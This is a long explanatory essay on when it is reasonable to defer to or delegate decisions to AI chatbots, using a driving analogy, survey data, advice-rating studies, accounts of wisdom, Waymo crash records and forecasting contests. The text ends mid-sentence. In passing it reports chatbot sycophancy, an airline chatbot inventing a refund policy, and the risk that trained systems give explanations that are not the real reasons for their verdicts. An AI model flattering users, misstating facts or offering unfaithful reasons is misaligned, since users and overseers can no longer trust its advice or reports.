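# When it is reasonable to let AI decide for you: chatbot advice and the "better driver" question

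## The comparison with a better driver, and the argument it carries

AI chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini answer questions in ordinary language. Many people use them for facts or help with work, and many also ask what to do about a chest pain, an inheritance or a marriage. Some treat the reply as one opinion among several, while others let it decide for them. Whether it is ever reasonable to let a chatbot decide is partly an old philosophical question, since people have always had to judge how far to trust doctors, lawyers and priests. It is also a factual question about how good the advice is and how relying on it affects people.

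A comparison with driving makes the case for letting AI decide for you look simple. Suppose Joan leaves a wedding at one in the morning, so tired after a week of double shifts that she can hardly keep her eyes open. She gives her keys to her friend Peter, who is rested and is the better driver anyway. Nobody would think less of her for it. On Monday, still tired, she asks a chatbot whether she should leave her job. She has been at the firm for eleven years, dislikes her new manager, and has an offer from a smaller company at slightly lower pay. If the chatbot is better at such questions than she is, the reasoning that justified giving Peter the keys seems to justify letting the chatbot decide about the job.

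Joan's question is an ordinary one. "Do I quit my job?" is among the examples in Boston 25 News' *Outsourcing your life to AI* (2026), a local television item on what people now bring to chatbots. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), based on a survey of 5,119 US adults in February 2026, found that 49 per cent use chatbots, up from 33 per cent in 2024, when Pew worded the question a little differently. Twenty per cent of adults use them to get medical advice and 10 per cent for emotional support or advice. Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026) puts use for emotional support or advice at 20 per cent among adults under 30 and 2 per cent among those aged 65 and over.

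Pew's list of uses does not include decisions about work, money or family. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), from Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center, comes closer to measuring these. It found in May 2026 that 27 per cent of internet-using US adults use chatbots for social, emotional or personal purposes, a category that includes people who only wanted entertainment. Of that group, 38 per cent had asked for advice on personal matters such as relationships or life choices in the previous six months, or about one in ten internet-using adults. Thirty-nine per cent of the group had used a chatbot to think about their career or education, and 31 per cent to deal with major family issues.

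*How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), from Claude's maker, Anthropic, draws on a random sample of a million conversations from March and April 2026, cut to about 639,000 by filtering for unique users. An automatic classifier picked out roughly 38,000 conversations, or 6 per cent, in which people asked what they themselves should do, typically in the form "Should I…?". Work and career made up 26 per cent of these, so close to ten thousand people in the sample had asked Claude a question like Joan's.

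### Advice, deference and delegation

These counts combine people who use the answers in quite different ways. Advice is a recommendation that you weigh before deciding. Deference is accepting a verdict because of who or what gave it, rather than because its reasons convinced you. Delegation is letting another person or system make the choice and act on it for you.

Joan could move from taking advice to deferring to delegating without much noticing. She starts by taking advice, asking the chatbot what she ought to consider. It replies that her pension may suffer if she leaves before March, and that the new commute is longer. She looks up the pension rules, finds that the point is sound, and ignores the commute because she likes reading on the train. Two weeks later, sick of going round the question, she asks for a straight answer, and the chatbot says "leave". She defers to it and decides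 to leave, and when her sister asks why, the best reason she can give is that the chatbot was right about her car insurance and the boiler. By the next time she is restless at work, she has a version of the chatbot that can send email. She delegates the decision by telling it to find her something better and deal with it, and it compares vacancies, accepts an offer and sends in her notice.

The chatbot's words may be exactly the same whether Joan takes its advice or defers to it, but her decision depends on them in different ways. Suppose she learns that the chatbot had the pension date wrong. If she was weighing its advice, she has lost one of her reasons and should think again. If she was deferring, the error matters only as evidence against the chatbot's reliability, and she leaves as long as the verdict is still "leave".

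Delegation is different because it concerns who acts. A taxi passenger delegates the driving, though she may well think she is the better driver. Joan delegated when she gave Peter the keys, but asking the chatbot about her job is deference at most, since she still has to write the resignation letter herself and can stop halfway through.

It is hard to say how often people make this slide, but the most useful evidence on the first part of it comes from the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) had 2,302 UK residents talk for 20 minutes with the May 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o. Most participants discussed their health, career or relationships, while a control group discussed hobbies. Two to three weeks later, about 75 per cent of those who had discussed a personal problem reported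 that they had followed the chatbot's advice. The rate for career conversations was lower, at 64.8 per cent. The researchers also used an AI grader to estimate how consequential, reversible and time-consuming each piece of advice was, and found no difference between how often people followed low-stakes and high-stakes advice.

Those figures are striking, but they only measure whether people followed the advice, and people can follow advice because they have weighed it and found it good. The figures are also self-reported, and 59.5 per cent of the people who had only chatted about hobbies said they followed advice too. The gap of around 16 percentage points between the groups is a better guide to the influence of personal advice than the headline number.

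Some evidence suggests that people keep weighing AI advice rather than simply deferring to it. *Tailored to you* (2026), a study of personalised chatbots, cites an experiment in which Landes and colleagues varied how well an AI system justified its moral advice. People seldom adopted the advice when the justification was bad. In the Elon survey, 71 per cent of users agreed that AI gives them good advice, but only 46 per cent had "complete" or "a lot" of trust in its information and advice, so at least a quarter think the advice is good without trusting it a lot. *From Content to Strategy* (2026), which looked at people who use AI to help them communicate with others, found that participants whose relationships had benefited tended to use it less over time while, oddly, most of those who had noticed little effect wanted to keep using it.

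A chatbot's advice is harder to weigh, though, when people have no other advice to compare it with. In Wits University's *Advisor, confidant and friend (without benefits)* (2026), the ethicist Martin Bekker reports that many of his students take relationship advice from a chatbot instead of a friend, a counsellor or a therapist. Anthropic found that 22 per cent of the people who asked Claude for guidance mentioned having looked for support elsewhere. That figure is low, but it is a minimum, since others surely looked elsewhere without mentioning it.

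### The argument in five premises

Suppose now that Joan defers with her eyes open, and that someone asks her to defend it. The comparison with the better driver suggests an argument that she could give:

1. The system decides better than you do in this domain.
2. You have good grounds to believe that it does.
3. If so, its verdict should settle the matter, and you should not merely weigh it with your other reasons.
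4. Nothing that you lose by deferring outweighs what you gain.
5. Someone will answer for the errors.

So you should let the system decide.

The first premise is narrower than it looks. "Better" has to mean better by standards that Joan accepts, and in one domain at a time. Peter's skill on the road is no reason to ask him about her pension. The comparison also depends on the state Joan is in. On the night of the wedding, Peter only had to be a better driver than Joan was when half asleep, because somebody had to drive home then. The job offer can probably wait until Saturday, and a chatbot that outperforms Joan on a bad Monday may not outperform her after a weekend's rest.

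Good grounds are a separate requirement, since a system could be excellent without Joan being able to tell. She has sat next to Peter for years and knows that he can see the road at least as well as she can, whereas the chatbot has only her account of the firm, the manager and the offer. Anthropic does not want Claude to give overconfident verdicts when it has an incomplete or one-sided picture, and one of its examples is telling a user that quitting tomorrow without a plan "sounds like the right call".

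The driving comparison makes the third premise seem as if it has already been argued for. A car has one steering wheel, and two people who steer at once will do worse than either would alone, so a passenger who has accepted Peter as the driver should leave the wheel entirely to him. Joan doesn't have to make that choice about a job offer. She can treat the chatbot's verdict as strong evidence, add what she knows about herself and her manager, and decide based on both. She might still do better to put her own reasons aside, if she tends to make good advice worse by changing it, but that needs a separate argument.

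The fourth premise requires comparing gains with losses. When Peter drives, Joan loses forty minutes of practice that she does not need. If she left a career decision to a chatbot, her loss would be harder to measure, and it might include things that no better result could make up for, such as having made the choice herself.

The fifth premise seems to me less necessary when a decision affects only Joan, though few decisions of any size affect only one person. People often benefit from books whose authors are dead and can't compensate them for errors. Likewise, if the system really does decide better, Joan can expect to do better by deferring to it even if no one compensates her when it goes wrong, and she may choose to carry that risk.

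 If Joan's household lives on her salary, the others in it bear part of the risk without having agreed to anything.

"Let the system decide" may mean that Joan accepts the system's verdict and acts on it herself, or that she gives it her email password and lets it act for her. The five premises, even if they all hold, support only accepting the verdict. To justify delegation, the argument must also show that the system carries out its decisions well and that Joan could stop it in time if it did not.

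The argument also needs all five premises to be true, so it can be fairly doubtful even when each premise is plausible. Someone who gives each premise an 80% chance of being true, and treats them as independent, should give all five together only about a 33% chance (0.8 to the fifth power is 0.33). The premises are not independent, so the figure is only illustrative. On the night of the wedding, by contrast, Joan could be nearly certain of every premise.

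### Why driving is an easy case

That near-certainty comes from particular features of driving. To see how many of them other decisions share, we can return to Joan's decision about her job and add a family one: whether her father, who has begun to have falls, should move in with her.

When Peter drives Joan home, she has chosen the destination, and he decides only when to brake and which lane to take. A career question sometimes has this form. If Joan wanted only the highest salary within ten miles, a chatbot could look for ways to get it. More often she is unsure how much she cares about money, status or getting home by six, so "should I leave?" is partly a question about what she wants. The question about her father is mostly about what to aim for, because his safety conflicts with his wish to stay in his own house, and there is no agreed goal by which to judge a plan.

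Crashes can also be counted, so insurers and regulators can compare drivers, or self-driving cars, by how many crashes they have per mile. Nobody keeps a similar count for resignations. Anthropic concedes that it cannot tell from chat transcripts whether Claude changed anyone's mind or how people acted afterwards, and it proposes follow-up interviews to find out. Interviews would help, but they could not show how Joan's life would have gone in the job she turned down, which the comparison also requires. Similarly, if her father moves in and is miserable, no one can observe how he would have fared alone.

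Feedback on the road is also quick. If Peter brakes late, Joan knows within a second and can ask him to pull over. A bad career move may take two years to become apparent, and by then both she and the economy will have changed. Luettgau and colleagues questioned their participants again after two to three weeks. That may be long enough to judge a new exercise routine, but it is too short for a change of employer because it barely covers the notice period. Some family decisions give early signs, and Joan's father could try a month in the spare room, but others take decades to judge.

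Driving is central to few people's sense of who they are, though Joan's father may have minded giving up his licence much more than she expected. Most adults can be driven home without feeling any less themselves. But work is central to that sense for many people, and family is for nearly everyone. A daughter who takes her father in because a chatbot answered "yes" acts outwardly the same as one who decided for herself, but he might reasonably care whether the decision was hers.

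Finally, the law has rules about who pays. If Peter scrapes a parked van, insurers and courts can sort out the bill. The law also covers some chatbot mistakes. Boston 25 News recounts a case in which a tribunal held an airline responsible after its chatbot told a customer that he qualified for a bereavement refund under a policy that did not exist. But that error was easy to identify, and the loss was easy to put a figure on. If Joan resigns and the smaller company folds in the spring, she would first have to establish that "leave" was bad advice, rather than good advice followed by bad luck. The same problem that makes career mistakes hard to count also makes it hard to assign blame for them. In her father's case, the person harmed by a mistake may never have consulted the chatbot.

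Some parts of Joan's question share most of the features of driving. One is how much pension she would lose by leaving before March. That question has a fixed goal and no bearing on who she is, and she can check the answer against the scheme's rules the same afternoon. If the chatbot is reliable at such calculations, she gives up very little by taking its figure as final. But the chatbot gives the pension figure and its verdict on leaving in the same few paragraphs and the same tone, so Joan has to notice for herself where one stops and the other starts.

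## What would make a chatbot's advice wise

Unlike a pension figure, advice about whether Joan should leave her job can be correct in every detail and still be poor. The chatbot might tell her, accurately, that the smaller company pays less and that its office is nine miles further away, but this doesn't help if her real trouble is that she has stopped respecting the work. Clever reasoning may not help either. The chatbot might explain, without a mistake, how to use the offer to get a rise from her manager, but not consider whether she wants to work for him for another five years. Pleasant wording is an even worse guide to whether advice is wise, because a warm and graceful reply can encourage her to do something foolish, and chatbots have some tendency to flatter their users (sycophancy).

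These replies lack what people usually call wisdom. The argument for deferring needs something like it, because its first premise is that the system decides better than you do. A system that knows more than Joan and reasons faster, but is no wiser, decides better only on the parts of her job question that facts and inference can settle.

### Two accounts of wisdom

Aristotle's account of practical wisdom, in the *Nicomachean Ethics*, is the oldest that philosophers still use. He describes it as the ability to see what matters in a particular case and to act well on it. He separates it from cleverness, which is skill at finding the means to any end, good or bad, so a swindler can be very clever. Practical wisdom also requires good ends, and for Aristotle that means good character. A daughter who doesn't care about her father's dignity is unlikely to notice that he goes quiet whenever she mentions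 the spare room. Aristotle thinks practical wisdom requires experience too. Young people can excel at geometry, he remarks, but they seldom have practical wisdom, because it deals with particular situations, which people learn about by living through them.

*Imagining and building wise machines* (Johnson, Karimi and colleagues, 2024) is a more recent account, written mostly by psychologists and computer scientists. It defines wisdom by what it achieves, which is helping people cope with problems that calculation cannot settle. It calls these problems intractable and lists seven ways a problem can be intractable. Whether Joan's father should move in with her meets at least four of them. His safety and his independence cannot be measured on a common scale. Living together may change what both of them want, so she would later judge the decision by different preferences than she has now. His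 health is changing, and she has never done anything like this before.

On this account, people handle such problems with rules of thumb and with stories about how things might turn out. But rules of thumb conflict. A cardiologist needs to trust her own judgement to get through her work, but she also needs to trust colleagues who know more. Wisdom lies mainly in managing the rules: noticing which facts are missing, deciding which rule fits the case, and checking that the result isn't absurd. Johnson and colleagues call this metacognition, or thinking about one's own thinking. In one of their examples, a mother urges her quarrelling children to compromise over money for the sake of their relationship, but she would not do so if she found that one was exploiting the other.

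By this standard, a chatbot would advise Joan wisely about her father if it acknowledged that it had only her account, asked what he wanted, and treated "old people do best in their own homes" as a rule with exceptions. Johnson and colleagues thought that the systems of 2024 often fell short. They cite research in which language models were overconfident and misjudged their own abilities, for instance by claiming access to real-time information. That example is dated because many chatbots can now search the web, but they still need to recognise when they don't know enough.

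The two accounts disagree about whether a wise adviser has to care. A good fraudster knows the limits of what he knows, sees things from his victim's perspective and fits his story to the context. Aristotle would call him clever but not wise. Johnson and colleagues have less reason to deny that he is wise, because their definition of wisdom doesn't include moral aims. Some of the psychological theories they review do include them, and they observe that people who reason wisely tend to be more cooperative and more concerned with the common good. But they accept that what holds for humans may not hold for machines.

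When judging advice, it helps to separate seeing what matters from caring about it, though Aristotle requires both. Joan can detect the first more easily from the advice itself, since a chatbot's reply could be sensitive to her father's pride even if nothing in the system cares about him. She might still reasonably want an adviser who cares, because a person who cares about her father will keep looking after his interests when nobody is checking, and a well-judged paragraph gives her no assurance of that.

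### The same sentence from a friend and from a chatbot

If wisdom depends on character and experience, perhaps words cannot be wise on their own. The philosopher Robert Sparrow defends a view of this kind for moral advice in *Why machines cannot be moral* (2021). He imagines Adam, whose father is in a coma after a car accident. With further treatment the father would most likely live another ten years in reduced health. Without it he would probably die, and his organs could save three people. Adam consults an app that accurately reproduces the advice of a panel of ethicists, does what it suggests, and sleeps well.

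Sparrow thinks Adam is a fool, but he doesn't think this of Brian, who lets an app work out the interest on his mortgage, or of Charles, who acts on a garage engineer's diagnosis of his car. It makes no difference who does Brian's sum, as long as they are competent. But the decision about Adam's father belongs to Adam, and if he regrets it, he will feel remorse for what he did, not for how the app reached its answer.

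Sparrow argues, following the philosopher Raimond Gaita, that the weight of moral advice depends on who gives it. He doesn't conclude that people should never ask for it. Some people can stand behind their advice because they have lived in a way that shows they understand what is at stake, and they speak knowing that others may hold them responsible for what they say. A machine has no life of that kind, and no face or voice by which anyone could tell whether it was being serious or glib. Sparrow infers that machines can be neither wise nor foolish, and that they can offer moral advice only in the way a book can.

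Suppose Peter is thinking of leaving his wife. His friend Ruth, who divorced six years ago, tells him, "You'll be lonelier than you expect in the first year, and that won't mean you were wrong to go." That evening he describes his situation to a chatbot, and it produces the same sentence.

If a text's wisdom doesn't depend on who produced it, Peter has received the same piece of wisdom twice. This view has some merit, since people find some proverbs wise even though their authors are unknown. But most of us would think Ruth gave him more, which raises the question of what else she gave him.

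Ruth's advice is partly evidence, because she is reporting what happened to her. Scientific American's *Please Don’t Take Moral Advice from ChatGPT* describes a study in which students went on speed dates after reading either a profile of the person they were about to meet or another student's account of the experience. They expected the profile to be more useful, but those who read the account better predicted how much they would enjoy the date. First-hand testimony can be more useful than people think. A chatbot has no first-hand experience of divorce, but the text it learned from includes many accounts of it. Ruth is only one case, and she may have her own reasons for believing that it is right to leave.

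Ruth also chose her sentence to suit Peter, knowing that he treats every bad week as proof that he has made a mistake. "Look before you leap" and "he who hesitates is lost" are both good advice for some people, and the skill lies in knowing which to say to whom. The chatbot might have produced its sentence for an equally good reason, if Peter had told it enough about himself, or it might have done so because such sentences are common in writing about divorce. The reason matters because it affects whether the next advice will suit him as well as this did.

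The remaining difference, and the one Sparrow cares about most, is that Ruth will see Peter next month and will have to face him if she has misled him. That gives him a reason to take her seriously and is part of what makes her a friend, but it is less clear that it makes her sentence any wiser. Suppose Ruth had never been married and had copied the sentence from a chatbot. Peter would be right to feel cheated, and he would have less evidence that it was true. But if the sentence is true of him, it would prepare him for the first year just as well.

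Sparrow and Flenady (2025), in *The Testimony Gap*, extend the argument to everything machines state, moral or otherwise. They adopt the philosopher Robert Brandom's view that asserting something means taking responsibility for it. Brandom imagines a parrot trained to squawk "That is red" whenever it sees something red. If the parrot is reliable, we can conclude that something red is nearby, much as we would from an instrument, but the parrot hasn't told us anything. Sparrow and Flenady think a chatbot's outputs are like the parrot's squawks, and give us reasons for belief only if some person vouches for them.

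Peter, however, can vouch for some of the advice himself. If he thinks about his own temperament, remembers how his brother was after a separation, and finds the warning convincing, he has his own reasons to believe it, and it hardly matters where he first read it. He cannot do this if the chatbot tells him only that he should leave, without saying why. Sparrow's point about standing is therefore a weak objection to taking advice from a chatbot and a considerably stronger one to deferring to it. Sparrow grants something close to this when he compares machines with books, since books have helped many people through divorces.

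His claim that machines can be neither wise nor foolish is harder to accept. He argues that we could never tell wise machines from foolish ones because they lack expressive faces and bodies. But people can often tell a wise letter from a foolish one without seeing the writer, and a long correspondence gives them more evidence than a single letter.

### What high ratings measure

If readers can recognise wise advice by reading it, it seems natural to ask them to judge chatbots' advice. Researchers have done this several times, and the chatbots have done well.

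Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024), in *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, gave 286 US adults ten pairs of short passages, each explaining why some act was or was not wrong. GPT-4 had written one passage in each pair. The other came from a class of 68 undergraduates taking introductory philosophy, whose best answers trained raters had selected. Participants who did not know that a computer was involved rated GPT-4's passages higher on almost every dimension, including virtue, intelligence and trustworthiness. When the researchers then revealed that each pair included a chatbot's passage, participants identified it more often than chance, possibly because it seemed better.

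Those results are less impressive than they sound. One of the acts was robbing a passer-by at gunpoint to get money for drugs. People don't need wise advice to know that this is wrong, though explaining why takes some fluency. The competition was also weak, since even the best answers in an introductory class come from beginners.

Dillion and colleagues (2025) set a harder test in *AI Language Model Rivals Expert Ethicist in Perceived Moral Expertise*. They compared advice from GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, with the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah's replies to readers' dilemmas in "The Ethicist", his New York Times column. Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Seem as Ethical as a New York Times Advice Columnist*, which covered the preprint, reports that 900 people recruited online rated the chatbot's advice as more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than Appiah's. One weakness is that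 some of the columns may have been in the model's training data.

*Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* (Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch, 2026) avoided that problem by using twenty dilemmas that the column published after GPT-4's release. Its pilot, in autumn 2023, also used better-qualified judges: 17 academics and clergy with expertise in ethics, 69 MBA students and 100 members of the public. People who rated single pieces of advice on a seven-point scale found GPT-4's and Appiah's about equally useful. Those who had to choose between the two preferred GPT-4's in 57 per cent of cases. The experts chose it in 55.5 per cent, but only 11 of them made that comparison, so their result is compatible with a clear preference for either.

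Their main study, with 642 people, bears on Sparrow's claim that the source matters. When participants saw both replies without labels, 46.3 per cent of choices went to the human expert. Labels raised the figure by about seven percentage points, to 53.2 per cent. In a third group, which saw only the dilemmas, 72.6 per cent of choices were for human advice. Meincke and colleagues interpret the difference between 72.6 and 53.2 per cent as a sign that people's resistance to AI advice fades once they see how good it is. But some of the difference may have arisen because the groups answered different questions. The third group said whom they would prefer to hear from, while the others said which reply was more useful. Someone could prefer to hear from a person and still find the chatbot's reply more useful.

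The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objected in Scientific American to treating such ratings as a measure of moral skill. He argued that Appiah thinks long and hard about his answers, and that an online worker who reads one quickly may have trouble accepting it even if it is right. The expert panel partly answers this objection, but even careful raters with relevant expertise see only the letter and the reply, which don't show much of what makes advice wise.

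*Beyond Verdicts*, a survey by Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar presented at the 2026 AAAI conference on artificial intelligence, covers 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that test the moral competence of language models. All but one looked at the models' verdicts, and 52 compared the verdicts with a reference answer, such as the judgements of experts or of people recruited online. Only 27 evaluated the quality of the reasoning. Snoswell and colleagues doubt that most difficult moral questions have a single correct answer, because reasonable people disagree about them. They would rather know whether a model's verdicts stay within reasonable bounds, whether it supports them with adequate reasons, whether it treats similar cases alike, and whether its mistakes are understandable.

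Nearly all the papers also gave the models cases in which somebody had already picked out the morally relevant facts. Snoswell and colleagues compare this to doing 99 per cent of the work for the model and testing it on the rest. They found only one paper that required a model to find the relevant facts in raw information, and only three that tested whether a model could recognise when it needed more information.

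This matters for Joan because she decides what is relevant when she describes her job in three paragraphs. She mentions the manager and the salary but leaves out something her sister would remember, that she has wanted to resign every November for six years. A chatbot might not ask whether she has felt like this before, and a rater who had only her three paragraphs could still give its reply top marks. The comparison with "The Ethicist" has the same limitation. Appiah is also a stranger answering a letter, so the studies show that GPT-4 and GPT-4o could match or beat a distinguished stranger, but not how they compare with someone who knew the letter writer.

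Ratings of single answers can also hide inconsistency. *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* (2025) reports the results of asking GPT-4o 1,000 times for advice on the trolley problem, in which pulling a lever would divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five. GPT-4o advised pulling the lever 41.5 per cent of the time and advised against it 30.7 per cent of the time, and most of the other replies avoided a clear answer. It is reasonable to find the trolley problem hard, but a rater might be impressed by a thoughtful "yes" without realising that the next person to ask could easily get an equally thoughtful "no". OpenAI's o1-mini was far more consistent, saying "yes" 99.2 per cent of the time, though consistency alone doesn't make an adviser wise.

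The most serious gap in the research is that none of the 69 papers investigated whether the reasons a model gives are the ones that produced its verdict. Joan can at least make a rough check. If the chatbot tells her to stay because of her pension, she can start a new conversation, describe the same situation without the pension, and see whether the advice changes. She would have to repeat this a few times, since the answers may vary even when the description doesn't. If the advice stays the same with or without the pension, it probably didn't depend on the pension, and checking the scheme's rules would not help her much in deciding whether to follow it.

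### Good drivers and good instructors

An adviser can also make good decisions but be bad at teaching others to make them. In experiments described in Scientific American's article on moral advice, people learned to play a word search game with advice from earlier players. Those advised by top scorers did no better than those advised by low scorers. A likely reason is that people who are good at something often don't know how they do it. Peter might be an excellent driver but a bad driving instructor, because he can't explain how he handles bends.

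The result concerns people playing a word game, which is very different from deciding whether to divorce. Still, it shows that a better judge is not necessarily a better adviser. A chatbot might reach good conclusions about careers but explain them badly, or explain poor conclusions well. The ratings studies mostly measured how good the advice seemed, which is some evidence of how well chatbots explain but much weaker evidence of how well they judge.

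If the top scorer cannot coach Joan, she could still get a high score by letting the top scorer play for her. Likewise, if a system decided well but explained itself badly, she would gain little by weighing its advice and might gain a lot by deferring to it. So the experiments don't count against letting AI decide, but they do mean that she couldn't tell from the quality of its explanations whether it was the better judge.

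### Whether to build wisdom that cannot be explained

That possibility underlies a disagreement about what kind of AI to build. Johnson and colleagues want developers to work on wisdom directly, by training systems to recognise the limits of their knowledge and balance different points of view. They think this may be more practical than trying to give AI the right values, since people disagree about values and today's values may be mistaken. They concede that making AI wiser could have unwelcome effects, particularly if the attempt failed or if machine wisdom differed from ours. But companies are making AI more capable anyway, and Johnson and colleagues think more capable systems are clearly better with some wisdom than without it.

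Johnson and colleagues argue in part that wise systems would be easier to understand, and they consider two theories of how people explain themselves. On the classical theory, the cardiologist notices that she doesn't know enough about a patient, consults a colleague for that reason, and can later truthfully give that as her reason. A system built this way could report the process that led to its decision. On the other theory, people have no such access to their own minds, so they infer a reason from what they did, and are often wrong. Johnson and colleagues think current chatbots seem to work in this second way. They would accept such explanations from a wise AI, provided the explanations fitted its past behaviour and constrained what it did next.

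A critic who values wisdom could still object to building systems whose wisdom nobody can put into reasons that others could check. If a system's explanations come after its verdicts, it could become wiser without its explanations becoming more accurate. People could then accept or reject its verdicts, but they could no longer work through the reasons to find a mistake. Training might make this worse. Johnson and colleagues themselves warn that a system trained on its outputs may learn to please human judges for the wrong reasons. If developers train a system until people find it wise, they may get wisdom or a good imitation of it, and its trainers' approval would not tell them which.

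However, we often rely on human judgement that nobody can explain. An experienced midwife may sense that something is wrong before she can say what, and a hospital should listen to her because it has seen how often she is right. A machine could earn the same trust at tasks where the results come quickly and somebody records them. But wisdom, as Johnson and colleagues define it, is for problems such as whether Joan's father should move in, where the results come late and are hard to compare with anything, so Joan has to rely mostly on the stated reasons. Johnson and colleagues suggest training systems to defend their choices under cross-examination by wise people, which would help if the reasons the systems defended were the ones that actually led to their choices.

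## What it means to decide better, and how chatbot advice turns out

If Joan can't tell whether a chatbot's stated reasons produced its verdict, she could still judge it by its results, as she judges drivers. Results bear on the argument for deferring because its first premise is that the system is the better judge, meaning that its decisions in a given domain turn out better than hers, measured by ends she accepts. So anyone who claims that a system is better has to specify the domain, the measure, the ends, and whom the system is better than.

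Suppose Joan's bank tells her that its chatbot makes better financial decisions than people do. The bank may mean that customers who followed the chatbot's advice had more money after a year. But Joan mostly wants to be sure she can keep her house if she is out of work for a few months, and a chatbot could do well on the bank's measure by recommending investments that put the house at risk.

The comparison could also mislead Joan. Suppose the typical customer picks an unsuitable savings account 30 times in 100, the chatbot 15 times, and Joan, who once worked in a payroll office, 10 times. The bank's claim would then be true of the typical customer but not of her. A good financial adviser might pick badly only 5 times in 100, but that doesn't count against the chatbot if Joan can't afford one. She needs to know how well she would decide without the chatbot, either alone or with whatever help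 she would actually get.

"Financial decisions" is also a broad category. A chatbot might choose savings accounts well but give poor advice to someone who has just lost her job, and a single average would hide the difference.

### When fewer errors cost more

Counting errors can mislead as a measure of how well someone decides, because some errors are much worse than others. Suppose Joan makes 100 decisions about running her house and gets 10 wrong, and each mistake costs her £100, for a total of £1,000. A system that makes the same 100 decisions gets only 4 wrong. Three of its mistakes cost £100 each, but the fourth is to let the buildings insurance lapse a week before a pipe bursts, which costs £2,000. The system's mistakes cost Joan £2,300, more than twice as much as her own.

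The result depends entirely on the one large error. If the loss from that error had been less than 7, the system would have come out ahead. If Joan knew beforehand that the system would go badly wrong on insurance, she could handle that herself and leave the rest to the system.

One loss of £2,000 adds up to the same total as twenty losses of £100, even if they do different amounts of harm. The two may be about equally bad for a household with savings, but a household without any could absorb the small losses over a year and still miss a mortgage payment if it took the large loss instead. The harm an error does therefore depends partly on who bears it, and two people could reasonably disagree about whether the same system decides better than they do.

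### Driving and forecasting

Driverless cars have the kind of record that would settle such a question. Waymo reports that its taxis had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026. The peer-reviewed *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), by Kusano and colleagues, compares Waymo's rates for eleven types of crash over 56.7 million miles with human rates calculated from police reports and state mileage figures. The largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections, and injuries in crashes that involved no other vehicle were also significantly rarer.

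Kusano and his co-authors work for Waymo, so an outside check is useful. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) reports one by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which US insurers fund. The institute found that Waymo's rate of crashes serious enough to report to the police was 68 per cent lower than that of human drivers in the same areas and years. This result covers Waymo, not driverless cars in general, because few other operators publish the mileage needed for such a comparison.

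The more harmful errors also seem to have become less common. In an earlier study of 7.1 million miles, Kusano and colleagues found 55 per cent fewer police-reported crashes than the human benchmark and 80 per cent fewer crashes with a reported injury. Deaths are harder to compare because the US has only a little over one road death per 100 million miles, so even a fleet that drove exactly as humans do would probably have had very few in 56.7 million miles.

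Jang also found that comparisons of crash severity can mislead. In one set of 167 crashes involving driverless cars, 28 per cent injured somebody, against 66 per cent of comparable crashes between human drivers. But more than half of the driverless cars had nobody inside to be hurt. Among those with passengers, the figure was 44 per cent, so empty cars accounted for about two fifths of the apparent advantage.

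Jang's data also suggest that driverless cars seldom cause rear-end collisions, a common kind of crash. In the more serious ones, a driverless car ran into the vehicle ahead about once for every eight times that another vehicle ran into it. Braking too sharply would also get the cars hit from behind more often, and the ratio would then make them look safer than they are, but Jang saw no sign of such braking in how the cars were moving at impact.

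On this evidence, the first premise is well supported for Waymo's cars, on the roads where they run, by a measure that nearly everyone accepts. But the comparison is with all the other drivers on those roads, including drunk and exhausted ones. Joan would do well to take the taxi at one in the morning, but the averages don't show whether it drives better than Peter, who is rested and careful.

Forecasting is closer to what people want from a chatbot, because it requires judgement about people and institutions, and developers build AI forecasters from the same language models as chatbots. On 5 September 2026, an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026). Metaculus is a website where people predict events. The cup's hundreds of entrants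 answered questions such as whether an EU country would restrict the building of data centres and how much a barrel of Brent crude would cost. Those whose predictions were closest to the truth for longest scored the most points.

The win surprised people who follow the contest. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reports that in July, Metaculus's own forecasters gave a bot only a 15 per cent chance of winning that cup. The same article warns that luck plays a large part in every forecasting competition. Only two of the ten leading humans in the spring cup were among the leaders midway through the summer one. The entrants also aren't necessarily the world's best forecasters.

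A separate contest gives a steadier picture because it has repeatedly matched a team of professionals against a team of bots. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that ten professional forecasters beat the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a lead far too small to distinguish from chance. In the second quarter of 2025, their lead was about 20 points. Four of the ten professionals still finished above every individual bot. The best AI systems are therefore now roughly level with professional forecasters on questions of this kind, and presumably much better than Joan.

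The winning systems differ from the chatbot on her phone, though, because their developers add programs that take a language model through a long research process. Astral Codex Ten cites a Metaculus estimate that these additions are worth about nine months of progress in the underlying models. The cup's questions also have exact wording and answers that arrive within four months. Astral Codex Ten asked two AI forecasters whether the rate of colds would halve by 2040. One put the chance at 7 per cent and the other at 8.8, and a human expert said 5 to 10. The agreement is reassuring, but nobody can score these forecasts until 2040.

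Suppose Joan asks such a system whether the smaller company will go bankrupt within two years, and it puts the chance at 12 per cent. That estimate is useful and probably better than her own guess, but she still has to decide whether the risk is too high for a household that lives on her salary. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, suggests that using accurate forecasts may now be harder than producing them.

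### What happened to people who asked a chatbot

A system could forecast well or answer medical questions accurately without making the people who consult it any better off. To find out whether it helps them, researchers have to compare people who asked a chatbot with similar people who didn't.

Bean, Payne and colleagues did this for medical decisions in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Nature Medicine, 2026). They gave 1,298 UK adults scenarios such as a young man's sudden, severe headache at the cinema. Three doctors had written the ten scenarios and agreed on the right response to each, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Participants had to choose a response and name the conditions that might explain the symptoms. The researchers randomly assigned some participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, all models from 2024, and the rest to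 use whatever they would normally use at home, mostly an internet search or what they already knew.

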